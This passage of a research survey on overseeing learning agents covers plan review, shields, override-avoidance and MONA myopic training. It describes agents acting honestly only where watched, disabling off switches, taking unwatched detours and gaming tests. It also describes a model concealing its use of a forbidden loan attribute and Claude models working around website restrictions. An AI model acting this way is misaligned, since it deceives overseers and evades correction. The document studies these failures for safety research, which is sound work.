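where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The score is zero if the answer was just as probable before the model wrote anything. They also measured sufficiency, by removing the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to another model, with and without the original question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model reaches the same answer both times.

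During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model had largely settled on its answer to those tasks before it wrote its reasoning. Where both scores ended low, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The reward had improved the answers in a way that someone reading the reasoning would not have seen.

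The same reward sometimes strengthened the link. On tasks such as advanced geometry, the model learned to write out intermediate results and rely on them. Both scores rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where at least one score ended high, models trained to reason beat models trained to answer directly by 18 points. In the driving results, rewarding only the path also made the text more consistent. A model rewarded for results can therefore learn to bypass its written reasoning, but does not always do so.

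Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For eight tasks with scores near zero, they trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Causal importance then reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, versus 0.05 without the explanations, and accuracy also improved. The second remedy was to add either score to the reward, which usually raised both without reducing accuracy. To check whether the model was just copying the question into its reasoning, they removed such copies and still found a gain in sufficiency.

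None of these studies tests the whole argument. That would require training two groups of agents on a reward that favours a harmful shortcut, one with plan review and one without, and counting how often each group takes the shortcut.

### Does difficulty explain the difference?

A model might depend on written reasoning only when it can't solve the problem without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by putting an error into one step of a correct solution, deleting the later steps, and letting the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

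| Test | Accuracy without errors | Followed the inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison used changed numbers as errors in the mathematics problems and false statements elsewhere. To check whether this difference mattered, Jia and Mu also inserted false statements into the school mathematics, and the model followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in the harder arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard, it followed 64.5%. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error, and a Llama model showed the same pattern.

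The pattern was weaker in a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning, which followed fewer errors overall. When it didn't follow an error, it may have ignored its own text, or it may have used the text by noticing the error and repairing it. The experiment can't reliably distinguish these, because the share of non-following cases labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% when the researchers reworded the instructions for the model that classified the answers. Only the share of errors followed stayed stable.

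Difficulty explains some of the disagreement between studies. It is consistent with the results on puzzles that models solved equally well without reasoning, and with the robot result, where the text mattered most when the scene didn't reveal the goal. But the eight puzzle types that Yu and colleagues chose for their first remedy were hard for the model, which levelled off at about 30% accuracy, and its reasoning still had almost no influence on its answers. With the worked explanations, the reasoning did influence the answers. A model seems to depend on written steps when it needs them and can also produce useful ones, and making a task hard doesn't give the model that ability.

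Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring. They conclude that on easy tasks the text carries no signal, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can intervene. The second point doesn't apply if the agent has to wait for approval. A supervisor who reads the robot's plan at the depot can still correct it, and if errors in the plan carry over to the action, the correction will too.

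### When a plan check binds

A plan check is effective if approving, rejecting or correcting the plan changes what the agent does. This is most likely when the component that acts gets something from the plan that it can't get elsewhere. Suppose the delivery robot's plan starts with "read the battery gauge". If the motor controller receives only approved steps, it depends on them for its route and its permission to leave. If it also receives the delivery order and the camera image, it may be able to set off without the plan.

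Where the action has other sources, something has to compare it with the plan. Wu and colleagues did this before the robot moved. For each step of the written plan, the policy proposed ten sequences of movements, a simulator predicted their results, and a vision-language model looked for a result that matched the plan. The robot carried out the first match. On familiar tasks it succeeded 94% to 97% of the time. With an unfamiliar background and camera angle it managed only 45%, but that was over 17 points better than the best alternative. The predictions came from the same simulator in which the robot acted, so a real robot with a less accurate world model would gain less. The method also fails if none of the ten proposals fits the plan. (The next section discusses what agents learn when a filter replaces their actions.)

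The plan must also be specific enough to compare with an action. "Deliver the parcel safely" fits almost anything the robot might do, while "read the gauge before leaving, and recharge if it is below 30%" can be checked against two log entries. The check applies only when the agent makes a plan, so it covers fewer decisions as the reactive policy takes over more of them.

Even if a check in the plan determines the agent's action today, it may stop doing so after more training. Training on reward can weaken the link between text and action without visibly changing the text, as it did on almost half of the puzzles. An agent trained to win a reviewer's approval may also learn to write acceptable plans without behaving acceptably. Engineers therefore need to repeat the editing test after each round of training, on the decisions that matter most. For the robot, they would simulate a low battery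 and run two versions of the same plan, one with the check and one without.

The difference between the versions in this test measures how much the plan influences what the robot does. The share of runs in which the robot skips the check despite an approved plan measures the risk that remains even if the supervisor reviews every plan perfectly.

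## Blocking actions: what agents learn from being overridden

If approving a plan doesn't determine what the agent does, a supervisor can check its actions instead. A shield is a filter that removes or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. For the delivery robot, it could be a lock on the depot door that opens only after the robot has read its battery gauge. The lock works whether the robot planned to leave, reacted out of habit or deviated from an approved plan. But an agent that trains behind a shield also learns from it and, depending on the algorithm, may come to avoid, ignore or rely on it.

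### Before or after the choice

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield that can either give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check the chosen action afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The engineer computes the shield in advance from a rule, such as "the battery never runs flat on the road", and a simplified model of the environment.

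Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule from s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that can follow. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold. Suppose that a robot leaving without a check can still reach a charger 80% of the time, and is otherwise certain to break down. The risk is 0.2, so a threshold of 0.05 blocks the departure. If every action exceeds the threshold, a shield placed before the choice allows only the least risky ones. For a shield placed after the choice, the engineer decides what replaces a blocked action, for instance braking.

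A shield that acts before the agent chooses needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A shield that acts afterward works with any algorithm, but it can bias learning when it corrects an action.

In an environment without chance, an agent behind a correct shield never breaks the rule, however badly it has learned. This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The model must include everything that can happen. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a rule against entering certain states doesn't require correct probabilities. The model may even contain impossible events, but it must not omit possible ones. If a cold morning drains the battery faster than the model allows, the guarantee lapses.
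- The shield must be able to tell which states the agent may be in, so a faulty gauge can defeat it.
- The shield must stay in place. The risk formula assumes that the robot acts as safely as possible after the current step, and only the shield makes it do so.

When outcomes depend on chance, the threshold applies to each decision separately. A robot that takes a 5% risk of breaking down every morning has a 64% chance of at least one breakdown in twenty mornings.

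Pranger and Könighofer's software lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small problems. Nobody has such a model of the open internet, so developers of language-model agents use other filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This classifier filters actions after the agent chooses them, but it can misjudge an action, so it doesn't offer a comparable guarantee.

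### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what agents learn from overrides. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, the environment receives whatever action the policy selects. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before deciding what to allow in another. It can also represent other causes of modified actions, such as damaged motors.

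An agent can respond to overrides in two ways that raise its reward. It can move to states where the supervisor interferes less, or it can change its policy to avoid triggering the override where it is. Whether it learns to do either depends on the objective its algorithm optimises. The common objectives favour different policies only when someone overrides the agent.

Direct reward maximisation tries out policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Evolution strategies, for example, make random changes to a policy and keep alterations that score well more often. Policies score higher when they avoid overrides, so the algorithm favours both kinds of response.

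Q-learning instead learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, using the target

reward + γ × (highest value of any action in the next state).

This target does not include P_A, so the algorithm assumes that the agent can take the best next action even if a supervisor would block it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy would be best if there were no overrides.

Sarsa is similar, but its target uses the value of one particular next action instead of the highest value. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the policy selects, so it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment receives, so its values reflect future overrides. But it still chooses its current action as if that action will go through. It therefore learns to stay away from supervised places but not to disguise what it does in them.

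### The robot takes a detour

Suppose training stops counting reward at delivery, so skipping the battery check earns 1 and checking earns 0. On the usual route out of the depot, a supervisor turns nearly every attempted skip into a check. Nobody watches a second route, which costs 0.3 in extra time. With γ = 1, the learners value the two routes as follows:

| Learner | Watched route | Unwatched detour | Choice |
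|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximiser | About 0 | 0.7 | Detour |
| Empirical Sarsa | About 0 | 0.7 | Detour |
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.7 | Watched route |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | 0.7 | Watched route |

The direct maximiser takes the detour, skips the check and breaks down after delivery. The Q-learner stays on the watched route, tries to skip every morning and nearly always ends up checking. It hasn't learned that skipping is bad, but the supervisor keeps its influence, and the record of blocked attempts shows the engineer that something is wrong with the reward. (The next section covers removing the incentive for the detour by shortening the horizon.)

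The Q-learner's indifference may not hold if some actions are always blocked. Langlois and Everitt's proof requires every action to reach the environment again and again in every state. If the supervisor blocks every skip, the Q-learner never sees the reward for skipping on the watched route. If its estimates start at zero, it values that route at 0 and takes the detour.

The proof also assumes that the training log records the action the environment received. If the log instead records the skip that the robot chose, along with the reward for the check that replaced it, Q-learning takes the override into account as an ordinary feature of the environment, and the robot again prefers the detour.

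Langlois and Everitt did not study language models, but GRPO should resemble direct maximisation here because it scores whole attempts by their total reward. If attempts that go round a block earn more than attempts that run into it, GRPO makes every step of the higher-earning attempts more likely.

### Experiments with a supervisor who runs simulations

Langlois and Everitt tested their analysis in a small environment where an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

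The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, and it reached the same policy every time:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward on the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would try to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

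Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well only where the supervisor looks, and it earned more than the reward of 2 that an honest agent would have earned. The algorithm found this policy because it scored highest, and nothing in the algorithm represents deception. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

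Two further tests show a drawback of ignoring overrides. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. The algorithms handled the supervisor's override and the whisky's effect as the same kind of event. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

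An engineer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording the two kinds of event differently. If the log for the whisky task records the actions the agent chose, Q-learning treats drunkenness as a consequence of drinking, and the agent learns not to drink. The engineer can still log executed actions for the off switch.

### Does a shielded agent learn to be safe?

A company may want to use a shield during training and remove it later because it is slow or too cautious. Two 2022 studies reached opposite conclusions about what happens then.

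Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash. The shield calculated the chance of a collision over the next several steps and blocked moves that were too risky. Some agents trained with an "informed" shield, which also gave them a penalty of 100 for each blocked move.

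Every kind of shield improved results during training. The researchers then had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. The table shows the results for an agent whose reward encouraged it to cut off its opponent, a dangerous tactic.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks moves with a risk above 1% | 698 | 906 |
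| The same, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks moves with a risk above 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four agents did about equally well with a shield in place, but the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best when the shield was absent. An agent behind a shield never has the collisions from which it would learn which moves are dangerous, so a dangerous move can look like a harmless alternative.

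Penalties reduced the harm but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an informed shield penalizes moves that could lead to a collision some steps later, and that these penalties may be harder to learn from than the collision itself.

A penalty would also remove the Q-learner's indifference to overrides. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1 for every blocked skip. The Q-learner then learns that its best option on the watched route is to check, which is worth 0. The detour is still worth 0.7, so the robot takes it. Penalising blocked actions is therefore safe only if the shield covers every route, or if the uncovered routes lose more reward than they gain.

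Carr and colleagues found that agents could stay mostly safe without the shield. They used six small grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. The shield was active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the number of episodes in which the agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks.

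| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The studies probably differ mainly in what happened after the shield was gone. Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning for thousands of episodes in which unsafe actions could have consequences, while the Snake agents went straight from shielded training to unshielded games. With a gradual fade, the agent also meets its first dangers while the shield still prevents most of them.

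The two studies also compared their shielded agents against very different baselines. The unshielded Snake agent learned the game well and won 870 of 1,000 games. Carr and colleagues' tasks give reward so rarely that their unshielded agents often failed to learn them. In one task, the agent settled in a corner where the patrolling robots couldn't reach it and never headed for the goal. A shield can help such an agent by keeping it alive long enough to find the reward, but the Snake agent hardly needed that help.

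The studies also used different learning algorithms, and neither varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would gradually remove the shield from the Snake agents and continue training them. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 experiments don't resolve the question, because they compare training with and without a shield but don't test removing it. Even the gradual fade left some violations, so fading is suitable only where occasional violations are acceptable.

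### Harm that comes after the next step

A shield that examines only the next step would let the robot leave on a low battery, since nothing goes wrong in that step. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which the car can no longer avoid the fall. Their method does this however far ahead the danger lies, but it has to work through the whole model in advance.

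The Snake shield avoids this effort by looking a fixed number of steps ahead while the game runs. Each calculation took less than a second for up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Because its lookahead is limited, such a shield can detect a danger too late. Könighofer and colleagues warn that the agent may then be in a state where every available action is risky.

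Model predictive shielding checks whether the agent can still get to safety, rather than predicting what will go wrong. It uses a simple backup policy, such as driving to the nearest charger. A state is recoverable if simulating the backup policy from that state ends safely. The shield allows an action only if it leads to a recoverable state; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

Suppose the robot has enough charge for 12 steps, the nearest charger is 8 steps away, and the delivery lies in the opposite direction. After two steps towards the delivery, it has charge for 10 steps and needs all 10 to get back. A third step would leave it with charge for 9 steps and a journey of 11, so the shield blocks that step. The shield doesn't need to predict when the robot would break down. It also doesn't depend on the reward, so it works even if training stops counting rewards at delivery.

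However, the backup policy ignores the task. It sends the robot back to the charger even if another street would lead past a second charger on the way to the customer. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues therefore add a planner that takes over when the shield blocks an action. It searches for the best five-step sequence in which every state is recoverable, adding the critic's value for what follows. If it finds none, the backup policy acts.

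Each intervention gives the learned policy two training examples, the blocked action with a large penalty and the planner's action with the reward it earned. The second example shows what to do instead, which the penalties in Snake did not show.

In Banerjee and colleagues' tests on simulated vehicles, planned recovery triggered the shield 76% less often than the older method. In one version of the hardest task, the vehicle had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls around its goal. There, planned recovery reduced the shield's interventions from about 240 to 24 per episode and raised the average return from −0.9 to 13.0. The older method kept pushing the vehicle back from the first gap, so the policy rarely experienced what lay beyond it.

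The shield intervened less often, which suggests that the policy itself had become safer, but the policy still relied on the shield 24 times per episode. The method also needs an exact model of a deterministic environment, which a robot on a real street doesn't have. Planning took about 0.4 seconds for each step on which the shield intervened. Planning only one step ahead did not work, but short plans of more than one step eventually did as well as longer ones.

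### Working around restrictions in practice

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where its Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

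These cases resemble the robot's detour, since the restriction changed the agent's route but not its goal. They are a reason to test what an agent does after a block, as well as whether the block holds. Anthropic's escape classifier avoids part of the problem by ending the task, so the agent can't look for another way within that task.

The cases do not show that delayed reward caused the persistence, because an agent could learn it without any delay. If training rewards finished tasks but gives no reward for stopping at a restriction, working around the restriction yields more reward than stopping, even when every consequence is immediate.

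## Training with a short horizon on purpose

The robot in the last section took an unwatched route because it could then skip its battery check. The detour gives an immediate reward of −0.3, and the reward of 1 for skipping the check comes afterwards. If training counted only the reward for the current step, the detour would be worth −0.3 and the watched route 0, so training would give the robot no reason to take the detour. The short-sightedness that leads to breakdowns can therefore also act as a safeguard, because it removes the agent's incentive to prepare for later rewards.

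Such a robot would still ignore the breakdown. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that an overseer supply the foresight that training leaves out. Although the training method is myopic, the agent's behaviour can still serve distant goals, provided the overseer can see how each step serves them.

### One step at a time

MONA changes ordinary training in two ways. The overseer grades each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what follows. The update then treats every step as a complete episode, so no later reward counts towards an earlier action. Ordinary training without discounting favours the action with the highest

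immediate reward + expected later rewards,

while MONA favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the step improves the agent's prospects.

On a low battery, the robot still gets its immediate reward of 1 for skipping the check. An overseer who expects a breakdown adds an approval of −10, so skipping scores −9 and checking scores 0. The robot learns to check without having to connect a breakdown to a choice thirty steps earlier. The overseer's forecast can be rough, because any approval below −1 makes the robot check. But if the overseer puts the chance of a breakdown at only 5%, the approval is −0.5 and the robot skips the check.

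The approval can come from a handwritten formula, a model of human preferences or an AI rater. It can even come from a research project that takes far longer than the task, since the agent can train offline. Whatever the source, the approval must not depend on what the agent's action actually caused.

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacks

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as an agent taking one undesired action that earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

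The robot that falsifies its maintenance log, described in the section on shortcuts, carries out a multi-step hack. Falsifying the log alone lowers its reward by 3, and skipping a reading alone brings a penalty of 10, but doing both raises its reward by 2.

Under MONA, falsifying the log scores −3 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no use in the step gives it 0 approval, so the robot leaves the log alone. At each later reading, taking the reading scores −1 and skipping it scores −10, so the robot takes it. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognize the trick as harmful, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in its first step.

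Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. They draw the training set-up as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path of arrows from its action to a reward that counts for that action. In ordinary training, every later state and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, the paths end at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

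The theorem does not rule out an incentive to win approval by making the overseer believe that a useless step is useful, as long as the agent can do so within that step. The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent might still carry out a multi-step hack that its training gave it no reason to learn.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to invite multi-step hacks. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

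In the coding environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for length, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. Because the model could already solve such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

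After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test supplied an already sorted list, and the code returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward in this environment, but MONA did better on held-out tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method. Models in both groups tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

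In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from its summary alone. The researchers' rules forbade it to use one attribute of the applicant, and a monitor penalized any mention of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that using the attribute would increase reward. A model that ignored the attribute could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model that used it could be right every time and earn 1.

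Ordinary training pushed the reward well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA model's reward stayed near 0.4. A supervisor who relied on the monitor would have judged the two models equally fair. To test whether the forbidden attribute caused the decisions, the researchers changed only that attribute in the applications. The ordinarily trained model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

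The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of the attribute, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention the attribute before this training. So an engineer can't avoid the problem just by leaving the monitor out of the reward.

The third environment is a small grid called Camera Dropbox. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can push both boxes in if it first blocks the camera with one of them. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent with a long horizon should always block the camera if it can. Agents with long horizons learned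 to do this, but the MONA agent didn't.

MONA can also remove the habit of blocking the camera. When training started from a policy that always blocked it, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the hack.

These environments are simple. The two with language models have only two steps, and in the grid the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The experiments show that the mechanism works when the overseer's forecasts are good enough, but they don't show how often real overseers can make forecasts that good.

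### Longer horizons and rougher forecasts

Engineers can choose a horizon between the extremes by adding the immediate rewards of the next M steps to the overseer's approval of the situation at the end. A planner similarly adds the critic's value after its last simulated step. This objective excludes rewards after step M, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards.

In Camera Dropbox, lengthening the horizon made the agent block the camera more often. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents with a very short horizon often failed to push any box into the hole, and they needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking, but an engineer who doesn't know in advance what the hack looks like would have trouble finding that horizon.

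Agents without approval needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval. In a version of the grid where blocking the camera took several boxes, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared, so the safe horizon depends on how many steps the simplest hack needs.

A shorter horizon can sometimes earn a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the two steps with the highest combined reward lead to a large loss that the one-step agent happens to avoid. By the same kind of luck, a short-sighted agent can take the first step of a long hack because that step is rewarded on its own, and then be close enough to the end to finish the hack. The researchers therefore can't prove that a short horizon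 rules out long hacks, but they argue that an agent is much less likely to stumble on a hack than to find one by optimizing for it.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve the forecasts by checking actual outcomes. In the loan environment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made a decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The training update was still myopic, and the agent no longer had any reason to cooperate with its future self. But hacking returned, as the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to base its decisions on the forbidden attribute.

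Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this step | Limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Rejects useful steps whose purpose the overseer can't see |
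| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee the reward from a hack without reporting that it is one |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

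They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in the successful experiments. The order is based mostly on argument. The experiment with the frozen model tested only one of the less safe constructions.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath set out to test more of this range, starting with the PPO data that the original team had released. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. The MONA agent hacked in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents, so these figures confirm what the original team reported but are not an independent replication.

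His new experiments replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that a step was part of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and the difference between the two probabilities was the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

The cause was probably weak optimization. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely manages to push a box has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence about the safety of learned approval. The classifiers may also have been too crude to teach any task. Most configurations ran only once. Training the same agents for a million steps would show whether they learn the task, the hack or neither.

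### What the safeguard costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose steps look pointless to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first judgment would have withheld approval, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned the move.

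The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each step equals the return that an expert would get by taking over after it. MONA then always picks the step that would be best if the expert took over next, and the resulting policy provably earns at least as much as the expert in every state. If the approval instead perfectly forecasts the return of the best possible policy, the agent's policy is optimal. Both results concern the reward as specified and assume exact forecasts, which no human dispatcher could give the delivery robot.

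Whether a short horizon is worth using depends on how reliable the outcome measure is. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a short horizon only makes the agent miss good moves. In the coding environment, a short horizon gave up only the extra reward that ordinary training found, which was worthless. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before turning to MONA, because people could still detect and correct most hacks at the time. They proposed MONA for more capable systems and for special cases where even a rare disguised failure would be unacceptable.

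MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding environment, for example, the model could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. That takes a single step, so MONA would have reinforced it as readily as ordinary training. The same is true of flattery within one reply. MONA replaces the problem of multi-step hacks with the problem of judging single steps, which Farquhar and colleagues consider easier in practice, though not in every case.

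How well this works depends on what counts as a step. They recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the delivery robot's whole shift counted as one step, the false log and the skipped readings would both fall inside it, and training would reinforce them together. Treating a whole interaction as a single action, as in the training that *GEM* describes, gives no protection against a hack spread over the interaction's tool calls.

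### Far-sighted behaviour from short-sighted training

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept part of his objection. A model that learns to pursue its own aims, or that developers give a settled character, could carry out hacks that its training doesn't directly reward. MONA removes one cause of hacking but can't rule out the others.

A related objection is that the agent needs foresight too, because the robot can earn more approval if it predicts breakdowns as the overseer does. An engineer can use Pitis's method, from the section on discounting, to convert any set of MONA scores into ordinary rewards with the same best policy. Skipping the check scores −9 and the best score available afterwards is −10, so with γ = 1 the converted reward for skipping is −9 − (−10) = 1, as in the original problem. So if every score is right, the two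 kinds of training lead to the same behaviour.

Ordinary training and MONA differ when a score is wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor at the far end of the yard gives a reward of 50 to any robot that passes it. With γ = 1, ordinary training draws the robot there from anywhere in the yard, because every step toward the sensor leads to the 50. Under MONA, the robot collects the 50 only when it is already next to the sensor, since the overseer has no reason to approve of the steps leading there. But MONA loses this advantage if the overseer bases approval on a prediction of total reward that includes the 50. To train a very capable agent, an overseer has to predict outcomes in detail, and more detailed predictions are more likely to include the gains from a hack.

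Far-sighted behaviour can also come from a part of training that nobody thought of as having a horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its readers like or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if the algorithm does not act on it, and they tested what makes the algorithm start to do so.

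In their main test for reinforcement learning, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. An agent trained with γ = 0 should therefore defect, and cooperation is a sign that later rewards are somehow affecting its training.

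A simple policy-gradient algorithm with γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's update was still myopic, but agents that cooperated had better results at the selection step, so they were more likely to be copied.

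Engineers who use MONA could make the same mistake. Suppose they train twenty delivery robots this way and keep those with the highest total reward per shift. A robot that happens to falsify its log loses 3, while an honest one loses 5, so the selection favours the falsifier. To avoid this, the engineers would need to choose between robots by a measure that a false log can't improve, such as a physical inspection.

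Cooperation also appeared without any selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0 and plain Q-learning, the agent cooperated in 80% to 90% of rounds. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets two of the four rewards: −0.5 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. If it repeats each move more than 75% of the time, cooperating has the higher average reward. The algorithm then attributes the benefit of the previous move to the current one. A short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even in a problem with two actions.

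Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another agent receives the later benefit of its actions. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of the simple algorithm, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster.

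These experiments used tiny models and didn't test MONA, but they show that engineers have to examine the whole training process, including how they select agents and tune settings, before they can say that later rewards have no influence.

### Should the overseer see the outcome?

MONA forbids basing a rating on an action's outcome, which another proposed remedy requires. In the shopping experiments on early ratings, Liang and colleagues trained better advisers by showing the rater a simulated outcome before they rated the advice. They did this because an adviser can distort the rater's own forecast of the outcome.

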